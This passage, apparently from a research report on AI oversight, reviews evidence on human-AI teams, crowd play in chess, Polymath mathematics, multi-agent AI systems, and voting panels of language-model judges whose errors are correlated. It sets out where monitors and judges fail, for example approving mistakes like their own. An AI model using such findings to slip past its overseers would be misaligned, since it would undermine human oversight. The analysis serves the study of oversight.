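An overseer and a powerful model are likely to be a much more unequal team than any of these groups. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together.

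The table gives the average results in standard deviations, which puts studies that measure performance differently on the same scale. A positive number means the pair did better than the comparison.

| Pair compared with | Experiments included | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | All | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Better of the two | All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
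| Better of the two | Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Better of the two | Creating something, such as a text | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Better of the two | Person stronger than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Better of the two | AI stronger than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, AI helped people, but a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Individual results varied widely. Few experiments had studied creative tasks, so the gain on them could be due to chance, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant.

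Results differed most clearly between pairs in which the person was stronger and pairs in which the AI was stronger. In one experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake and identified birds in photographs, with advice from an AI that was right 73 percent of the time on both tasks. People judged 55 percent of the reviews correctly alone and 69 percent with the AI, less than if they had always followed its advice. They identified 81 percent of the birds correctly alone and 90 percent with the AI, which was better than either the people or the AI did alone.

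If the person's errors and the AI's were independent, at least one of them would have been right on about 88 percent of the reviews and 95 percent of the birds. The pairs' accuracy came close to that level on the birds but fell well short of it on the reviews. The person made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the human-AI systems that Vaccaro and colleagues covered. The researchers suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

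This is discouraging for oversight, where the AI is usually the stronger partner. But average accuracy isn't all that matters. In medicine, for example, a person who makes the average decision slightly worse may still be worth involving if they prevent a few disastrous mistakes.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the meta-analysis found no overall gain or loss when it included only studies from 2022 and 2023, which gave some reason to hope that newer AI systems would make better partners. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since updated their meta-analysis in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which covers generative AI (language models and image generators). AI agents searched for papers and extracted the results, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. By October 26, 2026, the agents had included 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis.

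Human-AI pairs showed much the same pattern, outperforming people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations but falling short of the better partner working alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most studies never tested the AI alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20. All the studies were peer-reviewed, which can take a year or more, so many of them probably used models well behind the best of late 2026.

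Pairs performed better relative to the stronger partner when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had planned such a division in advance, too few to be conclusive. The newer evidence is only correlational, because experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways too, but it is consistent with the finding that human groups did better on tasks with separable parts.

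Some human-AI pairs do better than either partner alone, even when the AI is the stronger partner. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed 667 people's answers to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone got 55.5 percent right, and OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o got 71 percent. When people could discuss the questions with GPT-4o, they scored higher than either had alone. They improved even on questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer alone, so they can't simply have been copying it.

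Riedl and Weidmann applied the same analysis to an older experiment in which 1,621 people saw an AI's recommendation and its explanation but couldn't reply. Those people did worse than people working alone on every question the AI got wrong. Conversation may therefore help a weaker person make use of a stronger model, although the two experiments also used different questions and different AI systems. The possible gain shrinks as the model improves. If a model is right on 95 questions out of 100, the person can correct it on at most five and could reject a right answer on any of the other 95.

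## Records from chess, open mathematics and deployed AI teams

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the highest-rated chess player in the world, played a game against anyone on the internet who cared to vote on its moves. The laboratory experiments mostly lacked an opponent so much stronger than a typical member of the group. Records of this kind can show that a group reached a certain level at least once, under real conditions and over months instead of an hour, but not why it did. Nobody assigned the participants at random or replayed the game with the group's best member alone, and very strong people were free to join. Memorable successes also get written up more often than failures, so the records are a poor guide to how often groups succeed.

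### Kasparov against the World

Kasparov played White and moved every other day. The World Team had less than a day to vote on each reply, and the move with the most votes was played. Microsoft (1999), which hosted the game, counted more than 58,000 voters over four months. *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999), an account by two World Team supporters, reports that only about 5,000 voted on a typical move.

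Four players aged 14 to 19 served as coaches, and each recommended a move. Between 90 and 95 percent of voters saw only these recommendations. The rest gathered at an online forum, where 10 to 20 people became the regular, respected analysts. One coach, the 15-year-old US women's champion Irina Krush, took the forum seriously. She kept a public tree of possible moves and replies, added the best ideas she received, and marked the refuted lines. The World played her recommendation on every move from 10 to 50.

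The ideas for moves came from several people. Krush found the surprising tenth move on a pocket chess set, checked it with her trainers, and asked another coach to support it. The eighteenth came from Alexander Khalifman, a Russian grandmaster who won a world championship while the game was going on. An anonymous forum member suggested the twenty-sixth. Krush and Regan (1999) recall in *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* that one of Krush's trainers spent a night testing it, and that it won the vote by less than half a percentage point, against the advice of the other three coaches.

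The many weak voters did less harm than one might expect. On one move, 2.4 percent of the votes were for illegal moves. But a position offers roughly 30 legal moves, so if half the voters chose at random, they would give each move less than 2 percent of the total vote. The other half, split between two sensible recommendations, would easily decide the result.

Kasparov won after 62 moves, when 51 percent of voters chose to resign. Many World Team members blamed the voting, especially on moves 51 and 52, when voters rejected the forum's choice. Some people boasted that they had rigged the vote on move 51. Microsoft said that was impossible, but one member then cast 5 percent of the votes on a later move by himself. Years later, computers worked out the ending completely, and the results suggest that something else caused the loss.

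| Move | Krush's recommendation | What the World played | Position afterwards, with perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | A king move | A pawn move, by 39% to 34% | Draw |
| 52 | A king move | A different king move, with 42% | Draw |
| 54 | A pawn move | The same pawn move | Lost |
| 58 | A queen move, which arrived late | A different queen move, by 49% to 44% | Already lost |

On move 54, the other three coaches all recommended moves that would have held the draw. The World followed Krush, who had earned its trust over the previous months, and lost. She and the forum had relied partly on computer tables for endings with fewer pieces. Their method of finding and explaining good moves had served the World well, but it also meant that one mistake by Krush and the forum could decide the vote.

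It is unclear how far the group outperformed its best member. Michael Nielsen, in *Kasparov versus the World*, takes the game as convincing evidence that large groups can solve creative problems well beyond any member's reach. A chess player replied in the comments that Krush and Khalifman had done the real work, and that Kasparov was only about 150 rating points above Khalifman. The standard rating formula gives a player with that deficit an expected score of about 30 percent, counting a draw as half a win, so one loss is very weak evidence about whether the World was stronger than Khalifman alone. The slow pace also helped, because the World's analysts could move pieces on a board and look up earlier games.

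Kasparov also had help. He consulted other players and a chess program, and he could see the World Team's plans by reading its public forum. He said he had never put so much effort into a game, so the World's play was impressive, but the match was between two unequal teams.

### Amateurs, grandmasters and chess engines

In freestyle chess, players may consult other people and any computer they like. Kasparov tried a simpler version in 1998, playing the grandmaster Veselin Topalov with a computer at hand for each of them. They drew 3–3, though Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games a month earlier. Kasparov wrote in 2010 that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

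In a 2005 freestyle tournament, two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, rated 1685 and 1381, beat several teams of computer-assisted grandmasters. A player rated 1685 would normally score about one point in 100 games against a grandmaster rated 2500. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that the chess machine Hydra also entered, in versions running on 16 and 32 processors, and that both went out before the quarter-finals.

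Cramton and Stephen used three ordinary PCs. They usually picked three or fewer moves, based on their own experience or the chess programs' suggestions, and each analysed different ones. When either found a promising line, they examined it together and compared the programs' evaluations. They knew from long practice which kinds of position each program evaluated poorly. In ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), they also give much of the credit to preparation. Stephen had tested one opening in hundreds of online computer games, and they used it in their only win of the final. Later in that game, they rejected a move that nearly every program favoured, because another move made their opponent's only sensible plan harder to carry out.

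Kasparov concluded that weak players with a good process could beat both a strong computer alone and strong players with a worse process. But Cramton and Stephen's ratings measured how well they played without help. Freestyle chess mainly required them to direct several programs and choose among their suggestions, and they may have been better at that than the grandmasters. Their result in one tournament could also have been luck, although ChessBase later reported that Cramton qualified for the final of the eighth event in the series.

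The human advantage shrank as chess engines improved. In 2007, a 32-processor machine playing alone came first among 112 entrants in a qualifying tournament, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). The best later figures come from *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014), a report by the director of a 30-entrant tournament. After 18 of its 29 rounds, people working with engines had won 24, drawn 59 and lost 13 of their 96 games against engines alone, scoring 56 percent of the points. If the two sides had been equally strong, the decisive games would split at least as unevenly as 24 to 13 about one time in ten.

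Most of this small lead came from the openings. People with engines had White, the side that moves first, in 54 of the 96 games, and 20 of their 24 wins came in those games. With Black, they scored only 44 percent. Against one private engine on very powerful hardware, they won four games, lost four and drew 22.

Nickel also describes a player who missed a win despite using several engines. The winning line included a rook sacrifice whose benefit became clear only about ten moves later. Several engines rated the position as a draw, and the player trusted them. His opponent saw the danger because the opponent's engine, Komodo, was examining the right move. In later tests, the engine Houdini needed 80 minutes to rank that move first, while Stockfish needed three. Using several engines helps in such a position only if one of them finds the move in time and the player takes the disagreement seriously.

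Even in the best years of freestyle chess, the human contribution depended on how it was measured. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used the 2013 engine Stockfish 4 to grade games that freestyle teams and unaided engines played between 2005 and 2008. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that agreed most often with Stockfish's choices, but their mistakes were slightly larger on average than the engines'.

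Some players believe that a person with engines is still stronger than an engine alone when there is enough time. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* argues this for games that allow days per move, in which a player can spend years building a private collection of openings. ChessBase sells software for building these collections, and the article gives no match results. If the article is right, the person contributes mostly by preparing in advance and choosing what the engine analyzes. An overseer judging a stronger model's answer to an unfamiliar question would have little chance to prepare this way.

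### Mathematics in public

A chess team has to choose a move by a deadline, whereas mathematicians can wait until someone has a proof. In January 2009, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether many people could solve a research problem together. He invited readers to post even half-formed ideas, and the collaboration became known as the Polymath Project.

The problem concerned a generalisation of noughts and crosses to a board with three cells along each side and many dimensions. If someone marks any fixed share of the cells, say 1 percent, the marked cells must include a complete line once the board has enough dimensions. Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson had proved this in 1991, for boards of any side length, using advanced methods from the study of dynamical systems. Gowers wanted a more elementary proof and suggested a way to begin.

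After about six weeks, Gowers announced that the group had probably solved the three-cell case, and the method soon extended to longer sides. Unlike the older proof, the new one gave an explicit limit on how many dimensions are needed. By his count, 27 people had written about 800 substantial comments in 37 days. A much smaller group did most of the work, including Gowers and Terence Tao, who have both won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

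The project showed that experts can make fast progress when they share unfinished ideas, because one person's failed attempt may contain the step that another needs. Mathematics suits this well, since participants can usually prove to each other whether a step is right. The project didn't show that a group of weaker mathematicians can do what a leading one cannot, because two of the world's leading mathematicians took part and nobody knows how long either would have needed alone.

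A later Polymath project allows a rough comparison with individuals. In 2013, Yitang Zhang, working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by less than 70 million. The Polymath group improved each part of his argument and reduced the figure to 4,680. That November James Maynard, who had recently finished his doctorate, reached 600 with a different method. He then joined the group, and together they lowered it to 246. The group was very good at improving an argument that divided into separate parts, but individuals found the new approaches.

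Another project, in 2010, failed to answer Paul Erdős's question about sequences of plus and minus ones. Tao solved it alone in 2015, using a simplification the group had worked out and a hint from a reader of his blog. An overseer may not be able to count on someone like Tao to finish a group's work, because the strongest reasoner available could be the model under examination.

### Teams of AI agents at work

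Anthropic's research system, which its engineers described in June 2025, uses a similar division of labour to answer questions that require a lot of searching. A lead model, Claude Opus 4, plans the work and gives parts of it to several copies of a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4. The copies search at the same time, each with its own working memory, and the lead model combines what they find.

On Anthropic's internal test of research questions, this team outperformed a single Opus 4 by 90.2 percent. One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, a list of large American companies. The team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single model searched one at a time and failed. This task is a disjunctive search repeated many times, so extra workers help.

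The strong model led the team, so the gain is not evidence that weak models can replace a strong one. The team also used far more computing. Anthropic reported that a single agent typically used about four times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) as an ordinary chat. A team used about fifteen times as many as a chat, or nearly four times as many as a single agent.

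It is unclear how much of the gain came from this extra token use. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens used explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. That figure is a correlation on a different test, so it can't be read as the share of the team's advantage that came from tokens, but it suggests that much of the benefit came from searching more. Separate memories may be a practical way to use more tokens, because one model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Measuring the benefit of teamwork itself requires experiments that give the team and the single model equal computing, which a later section covers.

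Anthropic's engineers warned that such teams were a poor fit for tasks, including most programming, in which every agent needs the same background information or the parts depend heavily on one another. Early versions of the teams sometimes started 50 sub-agents for a simple question.

An account from February 2026 shows when programming can suit a team. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. No model led the team. Each agent chose a task and left a note claiming it so that the others would work on something else. In nearly 2,000 sessions costing about $20,000, they wrote a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the Linux operating system.

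The agents worked well in parallel while there were many separate tests to pass. Compiling Linux was a single large task, so they all ran into the same error, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, and sixteen agents did little better than one. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, handle most of the files while the agents' compiler handled a random selection. If the result failed, the fault had to be in that selection, so different agents could look for different errors.

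Both of Anthropic's teams did well when the work could be divided into parts. The compiler team needed a trusted program to divide the work and tests to show when a part was right. An overseer checking a model's economic forecast would have neither. Carlini didn't run a single agent on the same budget, so his project shows what a team of equal models could build, but not how much of it one model could have built alone.

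## Experiments with votes among language models, and why their errors coincide

The simplest group of language models is one model that answers the same question several times. How much the extra tries help depends mainly on whether a program can test the answers or the group has to vote.

### Repeated tries with a good checker

In 2024 Bradley Brown and colleagues had models repeatedly attempt problems in mathematics, programming and formal proof. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), which reuses their data, reports that coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer, rose steadily with the number of tries. On one set of mathematics problems, the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right on 27 percent of single tries, but its coverage eventually reached 98 percent.

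The early tries helped less than the nominal-group formula predicts. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries, each with a 27 percent chance of success, would give coverage of 96 percent. Actual coverage was 61 percent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

With a good checker, a weak model can turn this coverage into accuracy. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) compared programming models of different sizes from the same family. The small models wrote eight programs for each task, and the researchers kept one that passed the visible tests. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), wrote only one program per task. The researchers used separate, hidden tests to judge which programs were correct.

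| Benchmark | 3 billion parameters, eight tries | 7 billion, eight tries | 32 billion, one try |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 74.2% | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| HumanEval+ | 87.5% | 89.4% | 85.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 19.8% | 27.5% | 27.1% |
| BigCodeBench | 58.2% | 62.7% | 56.6% |

By pooling its attempts, the 7-billion-parameter model matched or beat the much larger one on all four benchmarks. It was also faster and needed about a quarter of the memory. Pooled attempts by a weaker model can therefore beat a stronger model, but this result depended on giving the larger model only one try. A 14-billion-parameter model with eight tries did better than the 7-billion-parameter model on every benchmark, so the largest model would probably have won with eight tries too.

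Extra tries help most when the small model can solve the same tasks as the large one, only less reliably. On BigCodeBench, the 7-billion-parameter model was 8.7 points behind in tasks solved on a single try, but only 1.4 points behind after 50 tries. On LiveCodeBench, it was still 5.7 points behind after 50 tries, and even 500 tries produced no correct program for 57 percent of the tasks.

### When the checker makes mistakes

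Galanti and colleagues also had a compressed version of the 7-billion model write its own tests. After 50 tries it scored 53.5 percent on BigCodeBench, compared with 67.9 percent when it could use the benchmark's visible tests. Many right and wrong programs gave identical results on the model's own tests.

A checker that accepts some wrong answers limits what any number of tries can achieve. Suppose a model is right on 5 percent of tries, and its checker accepts every right answer and 5 percent of the wrong ones. In 1,000 tries, the checker accepts 50 right answers and about 48 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only about half the time. Iyengar gives a formula for the general case. If a is the chance that a try is both right and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted at all, then after N tries

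*chance of submitting a right answer = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)<sup>N</sup>)*

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, so the limit is a/s. With the same checker, a model that is right on 20 percent of tries can reach 83 percent, while one that is right on 1 percent can reach only 17 percent. The checker is therefore least useful on the hardest questions.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, drew the same lesson from two programming benchmarks whose tests miss some errors. They concluded that no number of tries would let a weak model match one try by a sufficiently strong model. When submitting a wrong program carried a penalty, the best number of tries was often below ten.

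Adding more judges may not help, because they can make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, got past at least six of eight model judges, so a majority vote would accept them. Voting makes accepted answers less trustworthy whenever it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. This happened on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

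Training a model to pick the right answer doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), going from 8 to 16 tries on hard problems raised coverage from 60 to 69 percent, but a trained selector's accuracy stayed at 38 percent. A checker of finished answers also may not help choose between half-finished ones, as *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. An overseer who wants to stop a bad plan early would need a different kind of checker.

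### Voting without a checker

Llama's majority answer was right only about 43 percent of the time on the mathematics problems where its coverage reached 98 percent. Those votes all came from one model, so a vote among different models might do much better.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The majority answer was right 84.3 percent of the time, about ten points above the average model, so the vote clearly showed weak synergy. But four models did better alone, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5 percent. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

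At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but at least one of 15 people guessing at random among four options would be right 98.7 percent of the time. Manrique and colleagues therefore credit the models with too much when they take the result to mean that the models collectively know the answer but voting can't recover it. Some of the shared failures also had little to do with legal knowledge. Several of the hardest questions referred to a document the models hadn't seen, and one had a misprint in an answer option.

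The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* did no better as a group. Three of the four tasks in the table below came from a dataset in which 100 people labelled each item, and the most common label counted as correct. In the first two tasks, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose the more plausible of two explanations, and in the last, the better of two chatbot responses. The final column shows the panel's estimated score if its members had made independent mistakes.

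| Task | Panel's majority | Best judge | Panel if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas a model that assumes independent errors predicted fewer than one. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9 percent of the time. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. More complex ways of combining the votes recovered at most about a tenth of the shortfall, even when they used the correct answers to set each judge's weight.

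Human votes seem to be less correlated than the models' votes. On the three tasks with human labels, ten people's answers carried about as much information as four to six independent votes, while the nine models' answers carried about as much as just over two. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the estimate treats them as interchangeable and the "correct" answer was itself chosen by a human majority.

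### Questions that every model gets wrong

A low correlation between pairs of models does not guarantee that some member of a large group will be right. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from the leading systems of June 2026 to small free ones, and counted the questions that all of them got wrong. The last column of the table shows the score of a perfect selector, which would choose a right answer whenever any model had one.

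| Task | Models | Questions | All models wrong | Best model | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 330 | 17 (5.2%) | 83.6% | 94.8% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 5 (7.9%) | 82.5% | 92.1% |
| GPQA, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | 84.6% | 100% |

The counts are small, so the true co-failure rate on MATH-500 could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent. The rate also depends on which models are in the pool, and adding one that solved some of the 17 questions would lower it.

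Chen then asked whether the correlations between pairs of language models could have predicted the 17 failures. A standard statistical model fitted to those correlations predicted a failure rate of 2.1 percent, or about seven questions. The actual rate was about 2.5 times as high. The prediction was accurate for two language models, but the gap widened as Chen added more.

A small example shows why pairwise correlations between models' errors aren't enough to tell how accurate their vote will be. Models A, B and C each answer four questions, and the table lists which models get each question wrong in two cases.

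| Question | Wrong in the first case | Wrong in the second case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and C | A only |
| 3 | B and C | B only |
| 4 | None | C only |

In both cases, each model is wrong on two questions and each pair is wrong together on one, so all the pairwise correlations are zero. Yet the co-failure rate is zero in the first case and 25 percent in the second. A majority vote would get one question right in the first case and three in the second, so the correlations don't determine the result of a vote either.

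Chen suggests that real benchmarks contain some questions that every model gets wrong. Adding models removes failures on other questions but not on these. Errors in the answer key would produce the same pattern, since capable models would all be marked wrong on the same questions.

The format of the questions matters too. Chen took 79 of the GPQA questions and removed the answer options, so that models had to write their own answers. At least one model had answered each question correctly in the multiple-choice version, but in this version there were ten that no model answered correctly. With four options, at least one model in a large group will usually guess correctly by luck. Overseers mostly face open questions, so multiple-choice tests probably make groups of models look better than they would be in practice.

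### Choosing the right model for each question

Chen also tested routers, which read a question and decide which model should answer it. In a pool of 15 models, the best was right 92.3 percent of the time, and a perfect router would have reached 96.7 percent. The most successful of four real routers captured 9 percent of the possible gain, which could easily have been luck. Two others did worse than always using the best model. The fourth was a language model that read a description of each model's strengths, and it sent every question to the same model. The wording of a question is apparently little help in predicting which strong model will get it right.

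Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from the 15 models and compared each group's simple majority vote with its best member. On average, the vote was about two points worse on easy questions and ten points worse on hard ones, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one.

In a mixture-of-agents system, several models answer a question and another model combines their answers into a new one, rather than taking a vote. Some systems repeat this over several rounds. Chen describes earlier work in which combining repeated answers from the single best model often worked better than combining answers from different models, because the weaker models lowered quality more than their variety raised it.

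The result changed when Chen used models of similar quality. He took six models that were each right between 74 and 86.5 percent of the time, and compared combining three answers from different models with combining three from the best model alone. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between repeated answers from the best model. The mixed group was 2.7 points more accurate on average, and did better in all 60 of Chen's splits of the data. On MATH-500, where different models' errors were more alike, the gain was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

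### Measuring whether models make the same mistakes

Counting how often two models agree is misleading, because accurate models agree mostly by being right. Two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on 81 percent of questions and both wrong on 1 percent. They will therefore match on 82 percent without having anything in common. A standard correction measures agreement beyond that level:

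*similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)*

If the two models actually match on 91 percent of questions, their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by accounting for the probability each model gives to every option.

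*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choices among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others to anyone.

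*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested whether models err in the same direction when they give estimates instead of choosing among fixed options. It used Fermi questions, which ask for a rough figure for something hard to look up. Repeated answers from one model scattered almost independently around that model's typical answer, so averaging them would remove the scatter. But the typical answers of 15 small models tended to be off in the same direction on the same questions, with correlations of about 0.65 after the researchers limited the effect of extreme values.

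*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of three older models on 568 yes-or-no questions. Spiro contrasts this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But part of the 0.77 comes from the method, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is the same for every model. Two forecasters who know nothing and always say about 50 percent would have errors with a correlation close to 1. Spiro's other comparison is more informative. The combined forecast of people on the site Metaculus had about half the squared error of the best model's, though the people could follow the news and the models had only the question and its background.

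### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups. Kim and colleagues found the same trend in all three of their datasets, and it remained after they allowed for models that shared a developer or a basic design.

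Newer models fit the trend on one benchmark, RewardBench. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.56 among the errors of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, compared with 0.20 among those of five small open models. Controlling for how hard each item was for the small models barely changed the correlations between the strong ones.

Nobody has established the cause. It may be similar training, since developers use much of the same text and similar methods afterwards. Goel and colleagues found the trend stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Progress may also remove errors unique to each model faster than those that models share, as *Three Ceilings* (2026) assumes in an economic model of expert services.

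Suppose two models each miss 30 questions in 100. Five of those are questions that every model misses, and the other 25 misses are spread at random over the remaining 95 questions. The correlation between the two models' errors is about 0.12. If both models improve and their random misses drop from 25 to 5, the correlation rises to 0.47, but the share of questions that both get wrong falls from about 12 percent to 5. The correlation can therefore rise even as joint failures become less common. In this example, the second model also catches a smaller share of the first one's remaining errors.

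Some evidence goes against the trend. On a second dataset, about safety, Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of three Gemini models were barely more alike than those of the small open models. *Three Ceilings* cites a 2025 study by Gorecki and Hardt that found real variety among models, which rarely all shut out the same person. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the two best models had almost unrelated results across 62 tasks, while the weaker models' results were closely correlated. That study measured how far responses drifted, not whether answers were right, so it is weak evidence about shared mistakes.

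The main danger for oversight is that a judge will approve an error it would have made itself. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model as 71 percent correct and a larger Llama model as 67 percent, although the Qwen model had scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

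Kim and colleagues tested language models as judges, with each judge grading other models against its own answers. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. Such a judge marks a stronger model's correct answer wrong whenever the judge's own answer is wrong.

Differences between models can also help in training. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on answers from weaker supervisors that had already been trained for the task. The strong models' accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.5 percent, passing the supervisors' 79.2 percent. They gained more on tasks where they and their supervisors had initially made different mistakes. Much of that pattern reflected differences in accuracy, but a weaker link remained after the researchers accounted for them.

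### When a panel is still worth having

The best judge usually beats the panel, but using it requires knowing which judge is best. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Qwen3-32B came first on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. Picking Claude for its SNLI result would have given a score of 68.3 percent on MNLI, compared with 72.0 for the panel and 67.5 for the average judge. A panel therefore offers some protection against picking the wrong judge when there is no answer key to identify the best one. The same paper describes a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues in which panels of smaller models outperformed single large judges, and attributes the apparent conflict to that study's use of the average judge as the comparison.

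A panel's majority vote sometimes does worse than even its average judge. The table gives some of Hossain and colleagues' results, with each panel's average judge first and its majority vote second.

| Panel | RewardBench | PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) |
|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% → 70.5% | 65% → 69.0% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% → 93.3% | 71% → 68.0% |
| Six strong and five small models | 78% → 91.5% | 67% → 71.3% |

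The strong and weak models made quite different mistakes, so the mixed panel provided the most independent information on both datasets. Its vote was the most accurate only on the safety data, where the strong models were only slightly better than the weak ones. That dataset has 300 comparisons, so the panel's lead of a few points could be chance. On RewardBench, three strong judges did better than the mixed panel.

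Choosing models from different companies is a crude way to get variety. In the nine-judge panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different companies. Measuring how models behave may work better. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) scored pairs of models by how differently they seem to produce their answers. Correlated failure was 48 percent lower in the most diverse fifth of pairs than in the least diverse fifth.

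Lower correlation is also worth less than it sounds. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If each accepts a share p of false claims and their errors have correlation r, that rate is

*p² + r × p(1 − p)*

If two models each accept 20 percent of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept the same false claim 9.8 percent of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 percent, while lowering each model's error rate to 15 percent instead reduces it to 6.8 percent. Gorbett and colleagues found average correlations of 0.36 for pairs within a model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. In their data, mixing families barely changed how often both models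 accepted a false claim. The rate fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with one type of classifier and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent with another.

They also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. Both models judge a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both accept both claims, they must share an error. On three of the datasets, between 8 and 37 percent of what a typical pair of models agreed on was false, and this check could prove an error in 2 to 11 percent. It misses any case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent.

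## Experiments with teams of language models that confer

When models only vote, one that has the right answer can't convince the others. Letting them talk should help with that and also let them combine facts or divide up a job, but it can make their mistakes more alike. Researchers often call such a discussion "multi-agent debate". The participants are usually equals looking for an answer together, and unlike in debate before a judge, nobody has to defend an assigned side.

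### Does talking add anything to a vote?

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks. The copies answered each question, then read each other's answers and revised their own for up to five rounds. The table gives average accuracy when every copy could see all the others' answers.

| Model | One copy alone | Vote without discussion | Vote after two rounds | Vote after five rounds |
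|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Discussion did a little better than a plain vote on some questions about medicine and common sense. It lowered accuracy most in arithmetic, where Qwen's vote fell from 99 percent correct before discussion to 67 percent after five rounds.

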